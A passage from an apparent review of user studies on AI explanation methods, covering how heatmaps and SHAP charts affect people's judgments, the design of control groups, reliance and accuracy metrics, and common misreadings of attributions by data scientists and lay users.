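Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, showed 43 people photographs masked according to an attribution and asked them to guess the object. They called this forward simulation, although participants were not asked to predict the model's answer. If the mask leaves most of a dog visible, people will recognise the dog whether or not the classifier did. Participants guessed correctly 89.7 per cent of the time with the new method and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. Here too, the explanation people preferred did not give the highest score. They chose the new method as the easiest to interpret in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2 per cent.

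### What the comparison group sees

Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment had three groups, and their scores show why the choice of control matters.

| Group | Participants | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 46% |
| Prediction only | 19 | 68% |
| Prediction and explanation | 65 | 74% |

The predictions alone accounted for 22 points of the 28-point gain, and the explanations added 6. Without the middle group, which saw only the predictions, readers might have credited the whole gain to the explanations. The 6-point figure is uncertain because it rests on a control group of only 19 people. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75 per cent.

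An experiment that compares "no AI" with "AI plus heatmap" adds both a prediction and a heatmap, so it cannot separate their effects. It can even hide harm, because if the explanations had confused people and lowered their score from 68 to 60 per cent, the explained group would still have beaten the no-AI group by 14 points. Müller excluded several target-detection studies from the review because of this flaw, and some medical experiments also lack a prediction-only condition. Showing the heatmap without the prediction doesn't solve the problem, since a red patch on a chest X-ray suggests that the model has found something suspicious.

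*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with the same three conditions, in which people chose between two answers about real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to help them, but adding explanations brought no particular improvement. If the explained predictions had been compared only with the no-AI group, the explanations could easily have seemed to help. The no-AI group is still useful because it shows whether people need the AI's advice at all.

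A stricter control shows participants the prediction with its confidence score. A low score already indicates a possible error, so a heatmap should add information beyond the score. Both groups have to see the score, because if only the heatmap group sees it, experimenters cannot tell whether the score or the heatmap made the difference. In the studies that Müller reviewed, adding heatmaps to confidence scores sometimes improved performance, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made it worse.

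Heatmaps might also help for reasons unrelated to what they reveal about the model, such as making people look at the photograph for longer. To test this, some experimenters show placebo heatmaps that are unrelated to the model and highlight random areas or the areas that stand out most to the eye. If people do as well with these as with the real heatmaps, the information about the model cannot be what helped them. Müller reports this result in an image classification task. In some other studies, people with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, but people with distorted or deliberately uninformative maps improved by similar amounts.

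A fake heatmap can mislead people, which makes the real one look good by comparison. In one forward simulation study in the review, participants did worse with unrelated maps than with no map. To show that a real heatmap helps, participants therefore have to do better with it than with either a fake heatmap or the prediction alone.

### From acceptance to accuracy

In an accept-or-reject task, three numbers determine the share of correct decisions:

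$$\text{accuracy} = a\,s + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose an AI has accuracy $a$, and people accept a share $s$ of its right predictions and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Underreliance is $1-s$ and overreliance is $1-r$. Agreement, the share of all predictions that people accept, is $a\,s + (1-a)(1-r)$.

An experiment that measures only how often people agree with an AI can make a heatmap seem helpful even when it makes their decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Without a heatmap, people accept 85 per cent of its right predictions and reject 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The heatmap makes them more trusting, so they accept 90 per cent of the right predictions but reject only 25 per cent of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 78 to 87 per cent, while accuracy falls from 78 to 77 per cent.

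The effect of the same behaviour depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| AI's accuracy | Agreement without and with heatmap | Accuracy without and with heatmap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% → 88.5% | 81.5% → 83.5% | +2 points |
| 80% | 78% → 87% | 78% → 77% | −1 point |
| 50% | 67.5% → 82.5% | 67.5% → 57.5% | −10 points |

The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 83 per cent. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects of the same heatmap just because one showed more of the AI's errors. Researchers who want to measure $r$ need many errors, so they may show more than would occur in practice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one AI answer in four was wrong, yet participants saw only three errors with each kind of explanation.

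When shown similar plates, Buçinca and colleagues' participants were right on 78 per cent of the plates that the AI got right and 63 per cent of those it got wrong. When shown ingredient lists, they were right on 81 and 48 per cent. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy comes to 74 per cent with similar plates and 73 per cent with ingredient lists, which hides most of the difference. If a paper reports $s$ and $r$ separately, readers can estimate the result for the AI accuracy they expect in their own setting. The estimate may be off, because people may become more wary of an AI that often makes mistakes.

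How often people agree with an AI only loosely constrains how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100 per cent if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3 per cent if they reject only right ones.

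### Recording a first answer

Even $s$ and $r$ don't show how much the AI influenced anyone. A person who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they reveal the AI's prediction, and then let the participant revise it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

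| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. A definition of overreliance that excludes these cases is narrower than the usual one, which counts every wrong AI answer that people accept, so researchers can't compare overreliance rates across experiments that use different definitions.

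Researchers can also use people's first answers to calculate how well a person and an AI could have done together. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's final decisions with the best possible combination of their own judgments and the AI's recommendations. A team may fall short of that benchmark even if it does better than either the person or the AI alone.

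Asking people for their own answer first can change how they treat the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Experiments that do this may overestimate how well people would perform with a system that shows its prediction immediately.

### When some errors cost more

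Accuracy counts every error equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Guo and colleagues propose that researchers specify the possible actions and states of the world, the probability of each state, and the value of each action in each state. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

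Researchers can then estimate, before recruiting anyone, how much participants could gain by judging each case separately instead of always taking the same action. For a chest X-ray task in which choosing no biopsy scores 0.5, Guo and colleagues estimated the possible gain at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score for the best fixed choice. If the possible gain is close to zero, even a perfect attribution could hardly improve decisions, so an experiment that found no benefit would not be evidence against the attribution.

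## How data scientists and lay users misread attributions

Researchers have found that both data scientists and people with no technical training can misread an attribution, even when it accurately describes the model. Most of the evidence concerns SHAP charts of tabular data, with less on heatmaps.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use charts to examine a model. The model predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants had SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees. The other six had charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. A GAM's charts therefore show the model's own calculation, whereas SHAP adds an explanation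 afterwards. All participants received a printed tutorial on the charts.

Kaur and colleagues had first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, and they built those problems into the task. For example, for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the recorded age with 38, the average. The model therefore learned to associate being 38 with high pay, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

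| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 in a tenth of the high earners' records | 4 |
| Data from 1994, for a model to use today | 10 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty misclassified cases, too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

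On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing. The two problems that most people noticed require general caution about data more than close reading of a chart. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants saw the spike at 38 and excused it. One commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP chart and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the model had learned the fault from the data, so the chart and the data were bound to agree. Both participants took the chart's accuracy as a reason not to worry about a suspicious pattern. The tools' popularity also reassured people. One participant admitted not fully understanding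 SHAP values, but supposed that such a popular tool displayed them for a reason.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw manipulated charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it or less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. One person who saw a manipulated chart wrote that a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

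The survey also asked what the axes of the charts represented. For the chart that explained a single prediction, 5.6 per cent of participants described the score axis accurately and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. A further 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all, and often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. For the chart of the features' overall importance, 1.9 per cent described the axis accurately.

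### The same data with and without charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it could not show whether the charts made people less careful. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added a control group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They asked 119 people who work with machine learning five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model trained on it. Two groups had static charts, and two had interactive tools that let them edit a case and see how the prediction changed. The control group had an ordinary programming environment without ready-made charts.

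| Group | Participants | Right answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 22 | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

People given charts answered quickly and often picked the wrong answer that the chart made look most obvious. One question showed the contributions of a person's features and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. Two tempting wrong answers were that the model predicted a low income because of the strongly negative intercept, the model's starting value before it adds any features, or because the person had never married. Someone who looked at one bar without adding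 up the rest could easily choose either. Kaur and colleagues attribute such mistakes to satisficing, the habit of settling for an answer that seems good enough.

The control group had some access to attributions, since its members could write code to calculate importance scores and, for the question above, open a hint that contained the chart. They used about three of the five available hints, twice as many as the people with static charts. The hints may explain part of the control group's advantage, but probably not all of it, because people with interactive tools used at least as many hints and still gave fewer right answers. A more likely reason is that members of the control group had to find information themselves. They more often read the documentation and wrote their own code, which may have made them examine the results more carefully.

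### Lay users and the feeling of understanding

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied people without technical training. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the cells were shaded according to their SHAP scores. Their task was to learn from these individual cases how the model behaved in general. A moderator observed 40 participants, and another 107 did the task online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

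People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people tend to think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP scores encourage the illusion because they leave out so much of the model. Their model consisted of 100 decision trees in which the features could interact, but each prediction appeared as just seven shaded cells. A user who knows the names of the features and has seen their effects in a few cases may feel that he knows how the model works.

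This casts doubt on experiments that only ask people how well they understood an attribution, since their ratings might fall if they had to use that understanding. Such ratings are still somewhat informative. In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between how confident people were that they understood the charts and how accurately they read them.

### Importance read as cause

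A high score means a feature affected the model's output, but people often take it to mean that the feature affects the outcome in the world. In the 2020 survey, one participant approved of how the model treated widowed people, reasoning that they earn more because they are more likely to inherit. The charts contained nothing about inheritance, so the participant was treating their own guess about the cause as support for the model.

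The spike at age 38 is an even clearer case, because the researchers had created it themselves and turning 38 doesn't raise people's pay. A reader could still explain the spike by supposing that people reach senior jobs at about that age.

It is easy to explain why a model that predicts income would give marriage a high score. Well-paid people may be more likely to marry, marriage may help people's careers, or marriage and high pay may both become more common with age. The score would be the same in each case. The difference may not matter much to a lender who only wants to predict income, as long as the pattern lasts, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to raise incomes or judge whether the model treats applicants fairly. One survey participant questioned whether a lender should approve loans for married people and refuse them to single people.

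### A score read as the effect of changing the feature

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature were different. They often cannot learn this from an attribution score, as the earlier example of debt and late payments showed. Data scientists get this wrong too, partly because they use the term "feature importance" for scores with different meanings. In a 2022 study, Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology compared what data scientists expect these scores to measure with what they do measure. They discuss the study in Cursor's *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*.

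Some attribution methods remove a feature, and others use gradients. Suppose a model predicts people's health, and a removal method gives a high score to one person's age of 25. The score means that being 25 rather than some other age matters to the prediction. It does not show whether the prediction would rise or fall if the person were older. A gradient score can show the direction, but only for a very small change in age.

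A score that compares a prediction with the average can be very different from a gradient. Suppose a car insurer's model predicts a 20 per cent risk of a claim for every driver under 30 and 8 per cent for everyone else, with an average of 10 per cent. Compared with that average, being 25 adds ten percentage points to a driver's predicted risk. The gradient is zero, because the model predicts the same risk at 26 as at 25. Someone who mistook the first score for a gradient would expect the predicted risk to change with each birthday, while someone who took the gradient for overall importance would conclude that age was irrelevant.

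Many of the data scientists Collaris and Weerts interviewed expected something the methods do not provide. Some thought a single score combined the two meanings. Collaris and Weerts put this down to the field's rapid growth and to convenient software, which lets people produce a chart without learning how the method works.

People can make a similar mistake with a chart that shows how predictions vary with a feature across many cases. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived. Changing the passenger's age to 70 would not reverse this prediction, because the passenger was travelling first class, but cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 would. Someone who saw that older passengers were less likely to survive could plausibly expect the change in age to reverse it.

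### One case read as the whole model

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, but people naturally generalise from the cases they have seen. If a loan applicant's long employment lowered the predicted risk by six points, a loan officer may expect it to do the same for the next applicant. That would be right if the model were additive, but in a model with interactions, long employment might matter only for applicants with high debt, and the officer may not see this from a few cases.

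Many tools also rank features for the model as a whole. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues) describes these rankings as makeshift, because the underlying methods were designed for single predictions. The software averages the absolute value of each feature's score across all training cases.

Features that affect individual predictions very differently can have the same average attribution size. Suppose one loan applicant in 20 has been bankrupt, which adds 38 points to that applicant's risk score, while having no bankruptcy takes 2 points off everyone else's. Suppose also that half the applicants rent their homes, which adds 3.8 points, and the other half own theirs, which takes off 3.8 points. Both features have an average size of 3.8 points, so they would rank equally. But a bankruptcy could easily decide an application, while renting would matter only in close cases.

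Data scientists sometimes recognise that they have too few cases to generalise. When Kaur and colleagues asked their 11 participants how to improve the model using 20 misclassified cases, eight realised that these were too few to generalise from. The question may have helped, since it drew attention to the small number.

### Guesses about what a chart leaves out

A chart of the most important features draws attention away from the rest, and readers may guess how the others affect the model. One participant in the 2020 survey concluded from the top features that ethnic or gender bias did not affect the model much. The chart could not establish that, because a model can treat ethnic groups differently even when ethnicity has a low importance score. It can do so through related features, such as native country or occupation, which were both in the census data. Some participants planned to use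 the charts to check automatically for social bias, which none of the tools could do.

A feature can also score low because the same information appears in more than one column. The census data contained education in two columns, so the model could divide its influence between them. If education was worth 12 points in all, the chart might show two bars of 6, both ranked below a feature worth 8. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed the duplication. The others could easily have underestimated how much the model relied on education.

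Legal experts were more inclined to object to missing information. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed people who work on law and AI several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores and contrastive explanations, which describe a similar applicant who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

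Their reaction is consistent with European Union law and guidance. The General Data Protection Regulation allows people to contest certain fully automated decisions, and official guidance recommends telling them which categories of data a system uses and why those data are relevant. A SHAP chart can list features and their scores, but it cannot justify the use of those features. For example, an applicant may learn that his postcode added eight points to his risk score without learning why the bank considers postcodes.

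State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the explanations complied with the regulation. The experts' views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of what lawyers look for in an explanation than of how SHAP compares with other methods.

### A sensible highlight read as proof of a right answer

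If a model appears to use sensible features, people may conclude that its answer is right. One survey participant with four years' experience of machine learning saw no "red flags as confirmed by the explanations", although the charts had been manipulated. With images, people usually judge this by checking whether the heatmap covers the right object, and the way the software draws the heatmap can affect their judgment.

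In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed participants an image and a Grad-CAM map, and asked them to judge whether the map was well aligned with an object in the image. The maps were full heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold. Zhao and colleagues also varied the range of scores that the maps displayed.

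The type of display significantly affected people's judgments. Zhao and colleagues infer that people use gradations, which heatmaps and contour lines show but a mask removes. They expected the display to matter most in ambiguous cases, because a map that clearly covers or clearly misses the object should look that way in any format.

Participants more readily accepted maps that extended beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. This preference could mislead them, because highlighting outside the object may be a sign that the model relies on the background, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. A map that covers only a dog's ears may look poorly aligned even if it correctly shows that the classifier used the ears. The instructions may have contributed to the preference, since two of the three criteria for good alignment concerned how much of the object, or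 of its most characteristic parts, the map covered.

People also accepted a map more often when nearly all its scores were either high or low. Such a map has a clear boundary, which may make it easier to match to an object, but the boundary does not make the prediction more likely to be right.

Even a saliency map that aligns perfectly with an object in an image does not show what the model predicted. Zhao and colleagues describe a photograph of a beagle on grass, with a map that covers the dog. The model could have predicted "grass", but a viewer would probably assume it predicted "beagle".

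### Training and redesign

Training has had modest results at best. All of the data scientists in the 2020 study had access to a tutorial, but few could explain what the scores meant. The tutorial may still have helped, since the study had no comparison group without one. In the survey, more experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, more experienced people still settled for plausible answers, but they were slightly less likely to choose the one that merely looked obvious in the chart. Experience accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in how often people chose that answer. These findings about experience are correlations, so they do not show that a training course would have the same effect.

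A simpler chart can help people read the scores. In 2026, Collaris, Liang and Willemsen reported two experiments with 546 participants that compared three ways of drawing SHAP scores. A bar chart starts every bar from the same line. A waterfall chart starts each bar where the last one ended, to show how the scores add up to the prediction. A force plot places all the scores end to end along a single line, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

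People did equally well with bar and waterfall charts, although the questions concerned the properties that waterfall charts emphasise. They seemed to do worse with force plots, whatever their skills and experience. One data scientist in the 2020 study had complained about judging sizes in a force plot, asking, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work as well as waterfall charts.

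A chart that is easier to read does not necessarily lead to better conclusions about the model. In the 2020 survey, people read GAM charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP charts. But in the 2024 experiment, the two groups with static charts correctly answered almost the same share of questions about the data and the model.

Interactive tools did not help either. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that they would make people think more carefully, but participants found them tiring, and one said that getting anything out of the tool "almost felt like too much of a burden". People who rated their set-up as easier to use put in less effort, so making a chart pleasant and quick to use may also make people less likely to question it. People with more right answers tended to be less confident in them.

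Another option is to add text to the chart. Chromik recommends this in *Making SHAP Rap* because charts leave users to interpret them, which even machine learning experts struggle to do. But text helps only if people understand the features it names. *Improving Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a person whose loan application fails because "character" was too low. The explanation is simple, but the applicant cannot tell what the lender measured.

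The same research team, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), tested a remedy in September 2026 in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one used to predict which customers would leave a telephone company and the other to predict who smoked. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the informative ones. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

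The researchers then turned the models' SHAP scores into short texts. Sixty participants compared pairs of texts about the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the text with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data. Another 59 participants rated the texts separately on a scale from 10 to 50. Texts with the more understandable features averaged only 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant.

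People may therefore notice the clearer wording mainly when they can compare it with the alternative, and users of a real system rarely can. Rossberg and colleagues also relied on participants' own judgments of what they understood, and did not test whether anyone could use the texts to predict the model's behaviour or spot a wrong answer.

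## Heatmaps and lay judgments of image classifiers

Experiments have found that heatmaps on photographs of everyday objects bring only small gains in some tasks and losses in others, even though they seem well suited to such images because lay people can recognise the objects and see where the colours fall.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict when a classifier will succeed or fail. They trained the image network VGG16 to detect 20 kinds of object. They asked 64 people with a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning, to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs.

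For each new photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in the other three. Half the participants saw heatmaps for these examples, made by a method that passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The new photographs had no heatmaps, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

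Participants who had seen heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who had not. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Heatmaps did not change how confident people were in their predictions.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Across all participants, 79.4 per cent of predictions were right when the network correctly found the animal, 46.9 per cent when it gave a false alarm and 36.7 per cent when it missed the animal. Participants who saw heatmaps were right on 49.2 per cent of false alarms and 43.8 per cent of misses, still below chance. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9 per cent of the time.

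If the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply that most of the heatmaps' benefit came from the animals the network missed. People correctly predicted about 30 per cent of these misses without heatmaps and 44 per cent with them, while their accuracy on the network's correct detections hardly differed. This pattern is tentative because only four of the photographs contained a missed animal and the researchers did not fully vary the order of the tasks.

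Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 83.9 per cent of the answers from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6 per cent of the answers from those who did not. People without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. The heatmaps influenced what people noticed, but they cannot mark contrast, lighting or the sepia tint described earlier. Someone who learns that a horse's legs matter to the network also still does not know whether it would recognise a horse whose legs are hidden by long grass.

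In a different prediction task, heatmaps made people less accurate. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The researchers had drawn the other four options at random from about 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of each photograph, made with Grad-CAM and two other methods.

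In the first experiment, workers picked the wrong label 81 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 73 per cent with them. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore ran a second experiment with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63 per cent against 73 per cent. The researchers had sorted the photographs by the probable reason for the error:

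| Probable reason for the classifier's error | Photographs | Right guesses without heatmaps | Right guesses with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the background or setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label was itself doubtful | 6 | 77% | 67% |

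Only the losses for look-alike classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant. The loss for look-alike classes may have to do with how the researchers chose the options. They drew the five labels mostly at random, so the classifier's answer was often the only one that resembled the object. Participants could find it by common sense, and the heatmaps could easily distract them.

The loss for backgrounds is harder to explain. One of these photographs showed a bathroom without a curtain, which the classifier labeled "shower curtain". A heatmap that covered the bathroom should have been a useful clue. But there were only 18 such photographs, and workers had to interpret five maps at once, so the result may not apply to a display with a single heatmap.

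A heatmap also helps little when it looks the same whichever of two classes the model predicts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 crowd workers learned about a classifier from examples, some with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers. Müller reports that heatmaps became less helpful in this kind of task as the features separating the two classes became more alike.

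### Accepting or rejecting a label

People who use a classifier usually have to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this decision with 320 lay users in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. The image classifier was ResNet-34, which correctly labels about 73 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. About half the users judged ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things. The rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds, many of which lay people cannot tell apart.

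For each photograph, users saw the network's label and its confidence score, and answered whether the label was right. They had first read a short definition of the label and seen three typical pictures of it. One group received no further help. Each of the other groups received one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap made by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score;
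- a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate program that took no account of the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

The researchers deliberately included many errors. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and another third wrongly. The last third were adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network fail. The average user's accuracy on this mixture was as follows:

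| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. Users did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog images, they did significantly worse with similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

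Nguyen and colleagues suggest that similar photographs worked better than heatmaps on ImageNet because a heatmap often covers the main object whether or not the label is right. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the heatmap covers the bird, and a user who knows neither species learns nothing from it. Three photographs of lorikeets show the user a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. With dogs, the comparison can mislead the user, because the wrong breed may look almost identical to the right one.

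#### The same answers, reweighted

Two-thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, far more than a user would normally meet, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the natural photographs in the two collections. They had sorted these photographs into six groups, according to whether the label was right and whether the confidence score was a good guide to that. "Easy" photographs had right labels with high scores or wrong labels with low scores, and "hard" ones had the reverse. To get the estimate, the researchers multiplied users' accuracy in each group by that group's share of the whole collection and added up the results.

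For ImageNet, this gave 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone and 88.8 per cent with Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps. A simple program that accepted every label with a confidence score of at least 0.55 reached 80.8 per cent. The same heatmaps added four points on natural photographs, compared with 0.2 points on the mixture.

The reason is that the heatmaps mainly helped people accept labels that were right. The next table covers only natural photographs, before reweighting.

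| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

With Grad-CAM, people accepted more correct labels and rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. The accuracy formula given earlier implies that such a change raises accuracy when most labels are correct. The biggest gain was on easy photographs with correct labels, where acceptance rose from 92.2 per cent without a heatmap to 98.0 per cent with Grad-CAM. These were only one in nine of the test photographs. In the full ImageNet, about 75 per cent of photographs are easy and most of those have correct labels, so this group accounts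 for most of the four-point gain.

That gain amounts to only about six answers, because each of the two percentages comes from about a hundred judgments. Much of it may also have had nothing to do with what the network had used, since users accepted 95.7 per cent of the same labels when they saw a placebo, the heatmap of the most eye-catching object.

Reweighting changed the results for dogs even more. Showing users similar photographs had lowered their accuracy on the mixture, but it gave the best result on natural photographs, 82.9 per cent. Users who saw similar photographs accepted 97.5 per cent of the easy, correct labels, compared with 86.7 per cent for users with the confidence score alone. The simple program scored 81.1 per cent on natural photographs, higher than users with the confidence score alone or with any of the heatmaps.

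Knowledge of the technology did not seem to make Grad-CAM more useful. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7 per cent. These groups are too small to show much about experts in general.

### Convincing heatmaps for wrong answers

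In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined how convincing people find explanations of right and wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, comparing Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have explanations built in. One, BagNet, produces heatmaps. The other two match parts of the picture to parts of training photographs. The pictures came from ImageNet or from a collection of bird species, and the researchers hid the class names.

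In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. Across the methods, participants found about 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

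Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. The small gap between right and wrong predictions shows that participants could hardly tell them apart from the heatmaps. But the study had no group without explanations, which would have had nothing to judge because the class names were hidden. Without that comparison, the result does not show how far the heatmaps caused people to believe wrong predictions, since people may accept most of a classifier's predictions anyway.

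The second task made it harder to agree by default. Participants saw four possible predictions for one picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. Overall they chose correctly about 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Their success with Grad-CAM depended heavily on whether the classifier's own top prediction was right:

| Pictures | Classifier right: participants chose the true class | Classifier wrong: participants chose the true class | Classifier wrong: participants identified its prediction |
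|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants picked the true species no more often than they would have by guessing, but more than half of them could tell which species the classifier had chosen. The heatmap for the classifier's choice evidently tended to stand out, even when that choice was wrong. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the classifier's answer but not decide whether to trust it.

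Kim and colleagues also asked participants how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They valued the explanations more for high-risk uses even though the explanations had done little to help them find mistakes. After participants learned their scores, their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly, as Chromik and colleagues found with SHAP scores.

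### Müller's review of 68 studies

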